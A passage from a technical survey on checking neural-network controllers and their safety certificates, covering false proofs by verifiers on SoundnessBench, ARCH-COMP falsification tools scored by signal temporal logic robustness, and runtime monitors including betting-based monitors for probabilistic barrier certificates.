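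4. They attacked the finished network much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second package of attacks, and dropped every problem in which an attack succeeded.

Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the counterexamples lie on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, in boxes 0.4 and 1 wide. The violations of the cart's false barrier also lie in small corners.

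They then ran four verifiers on the surviving problems, one of them in two versions. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT can each split a problem into cases in two ways, and the number of false proofs depended on which way was used.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks on which they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 10 or 7, depending on the splitting | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 or 4, depending on the splitting | Average pooling |
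| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh units (10), vision transformers (19) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

In all, at least one verifier claimed a false proof for 39 of the 206 problems. (PyRAT and the newer Marabou couldn't process the vision transformers, so their zeros cover less.)

The false proofs on average pooling all came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT relied on. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and averages the values inside. The library was written on the assumption that the window always moves by exactly its own width, and it silently returned wrong bounds when the window didn't. Both verifiers therefore agreed on a false answer, and an engineer could not have caught the error by checking one against the other. The library's developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. The planted inputs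 also refute Marabou's proofs, but nobody has pinned down the cause of its failures, though its developers suspect the connection to the optimiser Gurobi.

The benchmark is less sensitive than these results might suggest. Zhou and colleagues also put deliberate faults into alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tried them on four of the networks. One fault shrank the input box and the bounds computed inside the network, and it produced no false proof until the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. Another made the verifier skip some of its cases at random, and it had to skip at least 38% of the new cases in each round before it gave a false proof. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark detects faults, which it does if they are large enough. But a verifier could skip a third of the new cases in each round and still pass on these networks, probably because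 the problems are so hard that even a faulty verifier can't finish a proof. The cart's wrong push limit amounts to a shrinkage of 10%, which is below the level that produced a false proof on any of the four networks.

Verifiers have since become better at finding such inputs. The 2026 competition included a new version of the benchmark with 60 problems. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 violations, Vibecheck found 39, and no other tool found more than 14. Alpha-beta-CROWN's team had proposed the benchmark, which may have helped the tool. Even so, the organisers judged one of its answers on this benchmark wrong, along with eight of NeuralSAT's.

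### From networks to closed loops

Nearly all of this evidence concerns networks on their own, without a plant or disturbances. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition come closer. One, cersyve, merges a plant, its controller and a safety certificate into a single network, and a tool has to decide whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout a bounded set of states. Six of its twelve certificates were false. Nine tools found a violation in all six, and three of those nine couldn't prove any of the true ones. One of the three, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box and searches by running it, so running the network was enough to expose every false certificate in this set. The false certificates may have been easy to expose, though. The benchmark includes a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each control task, and the false ones were probably those that hadn't been fine-tuned.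 Errors in a certificate that has already passed a verifier are likely to be harder to find.

In the other benchmark, tools check whether a Lyapunov function decreases for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Of the 80 problems, 12 have a violation. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck found all 12, and two other tools found 9 and 8. The benchmark uses a small network trained to imitate the drone's equations, so proofs and counterexamples apply to that network. An engineer who wants to know whether a violation matters for the drone has to replay it on the original equations.

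The check applies to closed loops almost unchanged, since testing a one-step condition takes only slightly more work than running a network once. It is less clear whether the same bugs occur there. SoundnessBench exposed no false proofs on plain ReLU networks without pooling, which contain 137 of its 206 planted counterexamples, and the small controllers in this field are often of this type. The findings give more reason to worry about controllers that read camera images, and about certificates with smooth units such as tanh, which Chang and colleagues' method requires.

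Closed loops also have no agreed reference like the competition's, where the organisers can run the exact network in question. A plant's equations only approximate the machine, so two engineers may replay the same state and push and disagree because they assumed different friction. (Checking the certificate on the machine while it operates avoids this.) Counterexamples also differ in size. A counterexample to a network's claim is a single input, with at most 75 numbers in SoundnessBench, but a violation of a safety requirement is a whole run with a push at every step. The cart passes a wall at 0.9 only after a long series of pushes, nearly all outward and close to the limit, so the engineer is unlikely to find such a run among those she already has.

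## The view that testing must search for failures

Researchers who work on falsification think engineers should search for failing runs instead of waiting for one to turn up in simulation. They give each run a score for how close it came to failing, and a program uses the scores to choose the next run. Purely random simulation treats a near miss like any other safe run.

For the cart with a wall at 0.9, scoring greatly reduces the number of runs needed to find a failure. A program can score each run by the cart's smallest distance from the right-hand wall. It starts from a run with random pushes, takes the pushes in order, tries each at −0.1 and +0.1, and keeps the value that gives the smaller distance. It always keeps +0.1, because a push to the right puts the cart further right at every later step. The cart is past the wall after 22 pushes, which take at most 44 simulations to choose. Drawing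 every push at random would almost certainly find no failure in a million runs.

The same thing happens with larger systems. In the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems, one task is a simulated car whose speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The tool chooses the throttle and the brake, and in one version of the task it may change them only every five seconds. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) records ten attempts with random inputs, each with up to 1,500 simulations, and none broke the requirement. The search tool CRLFal broke it in all ten attempts, with a median of 24 simulations.

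### Scoring a run

Researchers call the score robustness. A program can compute it only if the requirement is precise, so most tools express requirements in signal temporal logic (STL). An STL formula combines comparisons, such as "speed < 120", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. The operator *globally* requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, and *finally* requires it to hold at at least one moment (*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, 2026).

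In the ARCH-COMP task NN, a neural controller levitates a magnet. The input is a reference, the position where the magnet should float, and the output is the magnet's actual position. The allowed error is 0.005 plus 0.03 times the reference. Whenever the error exceeds this limit between 1 and 37 seconds, the magnet must start a full second within the limit in the next 2 seconds.

The robustness of a formula follows from a few rules:

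- For a comparison, it is the margin, which here is the allowed error minus the actual error.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" and "globally" take the smallest value.
- "Or" and "finally" take the largest value.
- "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of minus A's value and B's value.

Suppose the reference stays at 2, so the allowed error is 0.065, and the engineer reads the position once a second:

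| Time in seconds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Margin | −0.235 | −0.085 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

At 1 second the magnet is too far off, so a one-second interval that meets the requirement has to begin at 1, 2 or 3 seconds. The worst margin is −0.235 between 1 and 2 seconds, −0.085 between 2 and 3, and 0.025 between 3 and 4. "Finally" takes the largest of these, so the value at 1 second is 0.025. The same calculation gives 0.045 at every later moment. "Globally" takes the smallest value over all these moments, so the robustness of the run is 0.025.

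The magnet's position could therefore shift by up to 0.025 at every moment without violating the requirement. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, similarly explain robustness as the radius of a tube around the run. If the error at 3 seconds had been 0.08, the robustness would have been −0.015 and the run would have violated the requirement.

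### The search loop

An input signal can take a different value at every moment, and an optimiser needs a short list of numbers. So the engineer first decides what form the signals may take. In ARCH-COMP's fixed format, the magnet's reference consists of exactly three constant stretches over 40 seconds, so three numbers between 1 and 3 describe an input. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Turn the three numbers into a reference signal.
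2. Simulate the magnet and its controller for 40 seconds.
3. Compute the robustness of the run, and stop if it is negative.
4. Choose three new numbers in the light of all the scores so far.

The form chosen for the input signals, called the input parameterisation, limits what the search can find, and for one requirement on the simulated car it mattered far more than the choice of optimiser. The requirement is that the car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In ARCH-COMP's free format, where each team chooses its own form of signal, the tool Ψ-TaLiRo draws a smooth curve through its chosen points, and it found no violation in ten attempts. In the fixed format, where the inputs move in steps, it found a violation in all ten attempts, with a median of 8 simulations. Random inputs found a violation in one attempt in the free format and in ten in the fixed format.

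Some tools try extreme inputs because failures often occur there. Breach first tries up to 64 inputs built only from the largest and smallest allowed values (Ernst 2021, in *ARCH-COMP 2021*). The cart's failing run uses an input of this kind, but there are about four million such inputs when the push can change at each of 22 steps, and two when one push is held throughout.

### How the searchers choose the next run

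Simulated annealing changes the current input at random and keeps the change if the robustness falls. It sometimes keeps a worse input to escape local minima, but does so less often as the search goes on. ATheNA uses this method but combines robustness with a second score, which an engineer writes by hand after studying the model. For the magnet, this second score favours a low reference at 20 seconds and makes up 80% of the total.

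Bayesian optimisation, which Ψ-TaLiRo uses, builds a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untried inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then simulates an input that looks likely to fail or whose prediction is very uncertain. Elimelech and colleagues warn that the method depends on assumptions, such as smoothness, that people often choose for convenience, and that it can do much worse on requirements with several parts.

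A surrogate is a fast stand-in for a slow simulator. ARIsTEO fits a simple surrogate to a few simulator runs and searches it for failures. It tries each failure on the simulator, and if the failure doesn't occur there, it uses the new run to improve the surrogate. FlexiFal trains a decision tree to predict robustness from the input. FReaK fits a linear model, computes the set of runs the model allows, and finds the run with the lowest robustness in that set.

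CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and builds the input piece by piece during the run. A network chooses each piece based on the system's current outputs, and its reward depends on how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation, so it gets feedback many times per run. Most of the other search methods get one number at the end. Planning methods, as Elimelech and colleagues describe them, also work inside a run. They grow a tree of partial runs, try different disturbances at the branches, and check each branch as it grows. This suits safety requirements like the cart's, which a single bad moment violates, but not requirements that a run satisfies only later.

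GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to propose new inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the names of the input signals and the scores so far. On the 120 speed limit, it succeeded with the first simulation in all ten attempts. A model given the signal names "throttle" and "brake" hardly needs a search to do this, so the result is weak evidence about how it would perform on systems whose failures nobody can guess. Khandait (2024), in *ARCH-COMP 2024*, also describes a tool that trains a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, to produce inputs with low robustness.

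### What the tools found in 2026

Eight tools took part in 2026. Each team ran its own tool ten times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. Five tools reported results for the magnet. The second magnet requirement, NNx, combines three conditions on how the position moves during the first three seconds. The table shows how many of the ten attempts succeeded, with the median number of simulations in the successful attempts in brackets. A dash means no result.

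| Searcher | NN, free format | NN, fixed format | NNx, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 10 (27) | 10 (158) | 8 (380) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (24) | 10 (114) | 10 (9) |
| ATheNA | 10 (142) | 10 (40) | 10 (194) |
| ForeSee | 10 (32) | 10 (133) | 0 |
| GLLMPro | – | 10 (113) | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (236) | 10 (83) | 10 (135) |

These numbers give little support to the view that random simulation wastes its runs. In the free format, random inputs falsified NN in every attempt, and did so faster than every tool except ARIsTEO, which failed in seven attempts. Free-format signals can change the reference more often, which probably gives the magnet more chances to settle too slowly. In the fixed format, every tool beat random inputs, but the gap overstates the benefit of guided search. ATheNA's median of 40 owes a lot to an engineer's hint. Ψ-TaLiRo takes 100 samples before its optimiser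 starts guiding the search, so with a median of 83 it found at least half of its violations without guidance.

NN is easy to break, though. A variant that allows a larger error, 0.04 times the reference instead of 0.03, has fewer violating inputs. In the fixed format, GLLMPro broke it in all ten attempts, ForeSee in five and Ψ-TaLiRo in none. The car's requirements also differ in difficulty. With fixed-format inputs, random simulation broke nine of the ten in every attempt, all except the speed limit of 120. The guided tools ARIsTEO and ATheNA never broke that one either. If a controller that has passed a verifier has a fault at all, the fault is likely to be hard to find, like a violation of the speed limit.

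None of the tools that reported a result could falsify NNx in the free format or the steam condenser (SC) in either format. A recurrent neural network controls the condenser, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run.

However, both requirements can be broken. In the free format, FReaK broke NNx in all ten attempts, with a median of 165 simulations, and SC in all ten, with a median of 29 (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, 2025). No other tool broke either one in that format. FReaK needed a median of 2 simulations for NN. It didn't take part in 2026, so the combined results on the neural controllers got worse.

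SC had been falsified even earlier. In 2021, the tool zlscheck found inputs that made it fail in all 50 attempts, using a median of 2 simulations when each attempt was allowed only 300. The developers of zlscheck had rewritten the model so that the tool could compute how the robustness changes with each input value and adjust the inputs to lower it. Breach, using pulse-shaped inputs, made SC fail in 48 of 50 attempts. Someone who saw only the 2026 results for SC might conclude that the controller is safe, although failing inputs had been known for years.

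### Re-running the submitted violations

For each attempt, the organisers require the team to submit the starting conditions, the input signal and the expected verdict. Khandait then re-runs the inputs on the reference model and checks that they stay within the allowed range, that the run violates the requirement, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report* (2023) publishes the 2023 traces and the results of these checks.

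Some reported violations fail the check. Part-X, a second optimiser within Ψ-TaLiRo, reported violations of two fuel-control requirements in all ten attempts, and none were confirmed. The check also rejected two of the ten violations that FlexiFal reported for one of these requirements. FalCAuN reads the outputs only at intervals, so it can report a false violation when a condition becomes true between two readings. According to Khandait and colleagues, its claimed violations of a requirement about a line of cars failed for this kind of reason.

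In other cases the check wrongly rejected a run. The throttle in one fuel-control task must stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs stayed just under that limit, but the exported file rounded them up to 61.2, so the checking program rejected them as invalid. The program also rejected runs that ARIsTEO and ATheNA had reported as violating the magnet requirement. Khandait and colleagues write in their 2025 report that they inspected these runs by hand and found that they do violate it. They suspected a bug in the program, but its developer had left the competition and nobody had time to find it. The 2026 check still didn't confirm the two tools' magnet results.

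A check can also be too lenient. In 2021, the first year of re-running, Ernst counted a run as a violation even if its robustness was slightly positive, because different software versions gave slightly different numbers. For the magnet the tolerance was 0.1, which Ernst calls "somewhat loose". The reference never exceeds 3, so the allowed error and the robustness of any run never exceed 0.095. Under the current form of the requirement, that check would have confirmed every run submitted as a violation, including runs with no error.

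### Where the score misleads the search

Robustness guides a search only if it changes as the input gets closer to a failure. The car's gear is a whole number, so a run is either in first gear or not, and the tools score this as +1 or −1, or as plus or minus infinity. Every run that satisfies the gear requirement gets the same score, no matter how close it came to failing, so the optimiser does no better than random sampling.

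Requirements that join several conditions have a different problem, which researchers call masking. Suppose a car must stay below a speed of 120 and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. One run reaches a speed of 60 and 4,600 revolutions, with margins of 60 and 150. A second reaches 70 and 3,000, with margins of 50 and 1,750. When conditions are joined by "and", the score is the smaller margin, so the runs score 60 and 50. The optimiser therefore treats the second run as closer to failure, although the first came within about 3% of the engine's limit. "If … then" requirements that mix speed and engine revolutions have the same problem. On two such requirements in the free format, ARIsTEO failed in all ten attempts while random inputs succeeded in all ten, though ARIsTEO's surrogate may be part of the cause.

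ForeSee deals with masking by following the score of one part of the requirement at a time. It broke both of these requirements in every attempt. But it never broke NNx in the fixed format, which random inputs broke eight times out of ten, so splitting a requirement into parts doesn't always help.

The third problem is a fault in a very narrow region of states. The normal controller is safe with the cart's wall at 1, but suppose training has left a spike in the network. When the cart is between 0.700 and 0.701, the command is +0.4, and the cart goes past the wall whatever the push. The search that earlier took 44 simulations now drives the cart steadily to the right. The cart reaches 0.686 after 11 steps and 0.718 after 12, skipping the spike. It then approaches 1 and the score approaches zero, but neither reaches its limit. The score rewards being near the wall and contains no information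 about the spike, so even a perfect optimiser of the distance would miss the spike unless one of its runs happened to land there.

### Searching on the certificate's own conditions

All of ARCH-COMP's requirements concern outputs of the system, such as speed, position or pressure, and none involves a certificate. An engineer who wants to test a certificate can change what the search minimises. For the cart's claimed barrier B = 0.9 − |x|, she can search for the state and push that make B as low as possible one step later. This search has only two variables, a position between −0.9 and 0.9 and a push between −0.1 and 0.1, whereas a search for an unsafe run needs a push for every step. Trying the four extreme combinations is enough to refute the claim, because two of them give B = −0.01. The same search works with the wall at 1, where a search for an unsafe run would find nothing however long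 it ran.

Chang and colleagues' solver and the optimiser in Ren and colleagues' test already search for certificate violations, one state at a time. The falsification tools need only a signal and a formula, so they could search for violations along whole runs with their existing algorithms. The engineer would add B to the simulator's outputs and write the one-step condition in STL. With the claimed λ of 0.9, a first push of 0.1 from the mark gives the cart's run a robustness of −0.01.

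A search over single states can return a state that the system never reaches from its permitted starting states. This might happen with the two false certificates for Decay. The engineer may reasonably ask whether such a state matters.

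## The view that certificates should be checked on the trajectories that occur

A certificate condition that fails at a state the system never visits does no harm. Some researchers therefore attach a runtime monitor, a program that tests the certificate at the states the system visits as it runs.

Henzinger and colleagues estimate how much work this saves. Suppose the value that a condition compares with zero can change by at most L per unit of distance. To settle the condition to within a precision c, test points can be at most c/L apart. A box with d sides of length 1 then needs about (L/c)^d points, while a run that covers a distance of about 1 needs only about L/c. With L/c = 100 and six state variables, the run needs a hundred points and the box needs a trillion. A longer run needs proportionally more points, but the count does not grow with the number of state variables.

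A monitor on the real machine also doesn't rely on the numbers used in the proof. On the cart, it records how the real pushes change B, so the mistaken push limit of 0.09 doesn't affect it. The monitor keeps running after the verifier has finished, including when the environment changes.

### Checking two states at a time

Yu and colleagues designed their first monitor, CertPM (Certificate Policy Monitor), for systems whose equations are unknown. It reads the state at regular intervals and raises an alarm if:

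- the state is unsafe;
- a starting state has B < 0;
- any later state has B < 0;
- the one-step condition fails.

The third test's alarm is justified even if the state reached is safe. A valid barrier function may be negative at a safe state, but a run that starts with B ≥ 0 can only reach a state with B < 0 if the one-step condition failed on the way.

In continuous time, the fourth test needs the rate of change of B, which CertPM can't compute without the plant's equations. It divides the change in B between two observations by the time between them, Δt. The error of this estimate is at most

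½ · Δt · (C_B·L_f + C_f·L_B) · C_f

Here C_f is the highest speed at which the state moves and C_B is the steepest slope of B. L_f and L_B limit how much the velocity and the slope of B can differ between nearby states. The formula works because the estimate equals the average of the true rate over the interval. The bracket times C_f limits how fast the true rate can change, so over the interval the rate changes by at most Δt times that amount, and its average differs from its starting value by at most half as much.

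If a state x moves with velocity −x, and B = 1 − x² on the range from −1 to 1, then C_f and L_f are 1, and C_B and L_B are 2. With observations every 0.1 seconds, the estimated rate of change of B is off by at most 0.2. At x = 1 the true rate is 2 and the estimate is 1.81.

At a state where B is at least zero, CertPM adds B to the estimate and raises an alarm if the sum is negative, with no allowance for the error. In this example it could raise a false alarm at a state where the condition holds by less than 0.2, or miss a violation smaller than 0.2. Halving the interval halves the error. But C_f and L_f are properties of the unknown plant, so an engineer without the plant's equations knows only that the error shrinks, not how large it is.

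Yu and colleagues' second monitor, PredPM (Predictive Policy Monitor), is meant to warn earlier. It estimates how soon the system, accelerating as hard as it physically can, could reach each of three kinds of state: unsafe states, states with B < 0, and states where the one-step condition fails. It warns when any of these times falls below a user-set threshold. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed.) PredPM searches for the fastest route with gradient descent, which can miss it, so the real time may be shorter than the estimate. In the plotted example runs, the estimated time to B < 0 reached zero before the estimated time to an unsafe state, so monitoring the certificate gave the earlier warning.

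### Retraining on the flagged states

Yu and colleagues use the alarms to repair the controller and the certificate. They simulate runs from random starting states, collect every state at which the monitor raised an alarm, and train both networks further on those states. If the controller is already good, they retrain only the certificate.

The first test system is a delivery drone with eight state variables that flies among 1,024 other drones. Its controller and barrier function come from SABLAS, an existing training method. The baseline is a simple monitor that collects only unsafe states. The table gives the share of time each property held, averaged over 50 further runs.

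| Monitor used for repair | States collected | Drone safe | B ≥ 0 | One-step condition true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original networks) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| PredPM, most sensitive setting | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

The original certificate was false for more than half of the flight time, so replaying a single run would probably have refuted it. CertPM improved safety more than the simple monitor did while using fewer states. This is good evidence that certificate violations are useful training data.

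The repaired certificate is still false. Its one-step condition fails about 9% of the time. If both figures come from the same runs, the drone also spends 0.87% of its time in unsafe states where B is at least zero, which violates the condition on unsafe states. Yu and colleagues say their repaired controllers carry no guarantee and could in principle be worse than the originals, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

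The second system is a ship with six state variables that sails a river among 32 other ships. Its controller was already safe almost all the time, but its certificate was poor. Yu and colleagues kept the controller and retrained only the certificate, first on alarms from 15,000 runs and then on alarms from another 20,000. The number of violations fell a lot. They also trained a Lyapunov function for the drone. Its value decreased as required 83% of the time at first and 91% of the time after a repair that used 25,000 runs.

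### Verifying the region ahead

CertPM finds a violation only once the system has reached it. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor runs a small exhaustive check during operation, on the region the system could enter next. They built it for barrier functions that are ReLU networks. After each observation, the monitor does the following:

1. It computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, whatever commands the controller gives within its limits.
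2. If this region contains no unsafe state, the monitor waits for the next observation.
3. Otherwise it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B = 0, and finds the flat piece of that surface on which the point lies.
4. It checks the certificate's condition on this piece, then on the neighbouring pieces, as far as they overlap the region.
5. If the condition fails on any piece, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as a switch to a backup controller.

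Ren and colleagues' test examines the same kind of flat pieces as the monitor, but it has to list all of them rather than only those within reach.

The system keeps moving while a check runs. Suppose the monitor reads the state every ε seconds and should always give at least h seconds' warning, where h might be the time a vehicle needs to stop. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor can do this if every check finishes within ε seconds and covers the next 2ε + h seconds. A check that starts at time 0 finishes by time ε. The next check starts at ε and may not finish until 2ε, so the monitor has to rely on the first result until then, and that result must still cover another h seconds. With a reading every 0.1 seconds and 5 seconds to stop, each check must cover the next 5.2 seconds.

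They tried the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another and has to stay within its line of sight. The state has six variables, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. They trained four barrier networks and ran SEEV, an exhaustive verifier, on each before testing the monitor on 323 runs from random starting states.

| Barrier network | SEEV's answer | Runs flagged, looking 4 seconds ahead | Runs flagged, looking 20 seconds ahead |
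|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | true, after 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | true, after 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units | none after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | false, after 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The third row is the best evidence for the monitor, because it found violations in a certificate that the exhaustive check couldn't settle. The flagged and unflagged runs in that row add up to only 306 at 20 seconds, so the count may be slightly off. The fourth row supports the strict view, since SEEV disproved that certificate in six seconds, before any satellite flew.

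The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 0.1 seconds available. But the proof requires every check to finish in time, which an average doesn't show. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks take longer near the edge of the certified set, where the region overlaps many flat pieces and a late answer is most dangerous.

The first step needs a model of the plant, so the monitor loses part of the advantage of watching the real system. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) predicts future states without a model by extrapolating from past ones. The soundness proof could use such a prediction only if it came with a guaranteed error bound.

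### Betting against a certificate about averages

A single bad step refutes an ordinary barrier function. Many systems are random, however, and their certificates limit only what happens on average. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, study such certificates. Their function is large near danger, so call it R to keep it apart from B. It has to satisfy:

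- R(x) ≥ 0 everywhere;
- R(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state;
- from every safe state, the average of R at the next state is no higher than R now.

If all three hold, the probability that a run starting at x₀ ever becomes unsafe is at most R(x₀). A rise in R during a run doesn't refute the certificate, because R may rise by chance. The monitor therefore needs a rule for how many rises are too many.

The monitor does this by betting that R will rise. It starts each run with a wealth of 1, and at each step it chooses a stake before seeing the next state. If R then changes by δ, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + stake × δ, so the wealth rises and falls with R. The stake is at most 1/R at the current state, and R can't fall by more than its current value, so the wealth never becomes negative.

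The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, which limits false alarms to 5% of runs. Suppose the certificate is valid. Then δ is zero or negative on average, whatever has happened before, so no stake makes the wealth grow on average. If the monitor stops betting once its wealth reaches 20, which is the same as staking zero from then on, its average final wealth is still at most 1. If a fraction p of the runs reach 20, they contribute 20p to that average, and the other runs contribute at least zero. So 20p ≤ 1, and p is at most 1/20. The argument works for runs of any length. This is Ville's inequality, and for a false-alarm level α the threshold is 1/α.

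The bound holds for any stakes that depend only on the past, but the choice of stakes determines how quickly the monitor detects a false certificate. Cao and colleagues keep running sums of the past changes in R and of their squares, and multiply both by 0.92 at each step so that old changes count for less. The stake is the first sum divided by the second, capped at the smaller of 1/R and 100. It is zero at the start of a run and whenever the first sum is negative.

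Suppose R goes from 0.10 to 0.12, then to 0.15, then back to 0.10.

| Step | Change in R | Stake | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +0.03 | 1/0.12 = 8.33 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 1/0.15 = 6.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

After the first step the sums are 0.02 and 0.0004. Their ratio is 50, so the limit 1/R applies, as it does after the second step. After the third step the sum of changes is 0.92 × 0.0484 − 0.05, or about −0.005, so the monitor stops betting until R has been rising again.

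This pause matters because a simpler monitor that always staked 1/R would have wealth equal to R divided by R's starting value. If R started at 0.10, that monitor would raise no alarm until R reached 2, which may never happen. The adaptive monitor keeps most of its wealth while R falls and bets again on the next rise.

The bet works on a log as well as on a live system, since it needs only the sequence of states. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes related work from 2015 in which Han and colleagues used barrier certificates to test models against large collections of recorded runs. The engineer has to fix the betting rule before she looks at the log. If she tries ten rules and reports the one that made the most money, the 5% bound no longer applies.

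The bound also applies to each run separately, so a machine that has a valid certificate and makes 100 runs a day could produce up to five false alarms a day on average. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the 5% among the runs. For 100 runs, this raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000, so the monitor takes longer to detect a false certificate.

### Alarms on true and false certificates

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on systems for which they knew whether the certificate was valid. For each, they drew 1,000 starting states and simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each state, with a false-alarm level of 5%. Their default threshold is stricter early in a run, falling from about 1,100 to 20 by the last step, and it keeps the 5% bound on false alarms.

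With the two valid certificates, the monitor's alarm rate stayed well within the bound. It was at most 0.1% from every starting state with one certificate, and the monitor raised no alarms with the other. With a constant threshold of 20, the highest rate was 0.9%.

One of the two false certificates had been valid for its system, an oscillator with two state variables, until Cao and colleagues added a random push from step 100 onwards. The other, for a system with a neural controller and a neural R, was false from the start because errors remained after training. Cao and colleagues flagged a starting state if more than 5% of its runs raised an alarm. They flagged 79.9% of the starting states for the first system and 78.4% for the second. With the simpler monitor that always stakes 1/R, they flagged only 17.9% and 23.8%.

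These percentages overstate how well the monitor would work in use, because flagging a state takes 1,000 runs from it. A robot makes one run at a time, and only 47.27% of single runs for the oscillator and 46.69% for the neural controller raised an alarm.

None of the oscillator's million runs became unsafe, but every alarm marked a real violation of the certificate's conditions. At one state, for example, R is 0.1986 and its average at the next step is 0.2032, which breaks the third condition. Retraining R on the collected runs removed all the alarms without changing the system. An engineer who shut down the machine at every alarm would have interrupted nearly half of these runs unnecessarily.

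*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar betting monitor and gives an example of a harmless violation. A robot starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves forward 0.01 three quarters of the time and slips back 0.01 otherwise. The certificate requires the distance to shrink by 0.005 per step on average. Between 7 and 3 units from the target the ground slopes, and the robot slips more often. If the chance of slipping rises to 35% at the steepest point, the distance shrinks there by only 0.003 per step on average. The certificate is false on the slope, but the robot still reaches the target.

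The robot also takes about 600 steps to reach the slope, and these steps provide no evidence against the certificate. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore let the monitor set its stakes mainly from recent observations or from states near the current one, which they found helps it detect violations confined to one area.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) shows that the same kind of bet can also provide evidence that a safety margin is wide enough, though how much confidence clean runs justify is a separate question.

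### When the alarm comes too late

Defenders of exhaustive checking object that a monitor checks only the states the system visits. A proof also covers future runs, whereas a month of clean monitoring doesn't guarantee that the certificate will hold at a state the system first enters tomorrow. The monitor will check that state when the system gets there, but by then it may be too late to act.

The cart with a spike in its controller shows the problem, because a single step from the spike takes it past the wall. The state before the crash would be normal, so CertPM would report the violated certificate only at the moment of the crash. A monitor that looks ahead could warn in time only if it can evaluate the controller at states the cart hasn't reached, or assumes the worst possible command at every step. The second approach would also raise alarms on many harmless runs.

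Betting monitors have a further delay because they need many steps to collect evidence. For the system with a neural controller, the monitor's wealth took about 300 of the 400 steps to reach 20. When Cao and colleagues cut the runs to 100 steps, the monitor raised no alarm. Without intervention, 42.88% of this system's runs became unsafe. Stopping each run at its alarm reduced this to 22.69%, so about half of the unsafe runs became unsafe before any alarm.

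The monitor did better on a simulated robot arm. The controller was π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. Cao and colleagues introduced six faults, such as rotating the commands by 90 or 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. They made 30 runs with each fault and locked the arm's brakes whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The arm left the box in 83 of the 180 runs without the brakes, compared with 19 with them. In some of those 19, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, before there was enough evidence for an alarm.

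To get this result, Cao and colleagues had to accept a higher bound on false alarms, about 27%, because they used a level of 10% and a threshold that was lower early in the run. None of the 30 runs without a fault raised a false alarm. With a constant threshold, 40 runs left the box despite the brakes, and with the default threshold 65 did. Under the weaker of the two forces, no run left the box, but the monitor stopped half of them, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10.

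People who favour monitoring can reply that a late alarm is better than none, and that for a network like the satellite's eight-layer barrier the engineer may have no proof. Henzinger and colleagues present their monitor as a complement to exhaustive verification. But this reply assumes a working fail-safe. An arm can lock its brakes, but a drone in mid-air can't simply stop. Henzinger and colleagues concede that if the system is already close to leaving the certified set, the fail-safe may not act in time. A violation that begins and ends between two observations won't raise an alarm.

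The monitor's lateness matters much less if the engineer uses it before deployment. In a simulator a crash does no damage, and she can save the run and retrain on it, as Yu and colleagues do. But she loses the advantage of watching the real machine, because the runs include only the pushes that the simulator produces.

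## Which certificate errors a concrete run exposes

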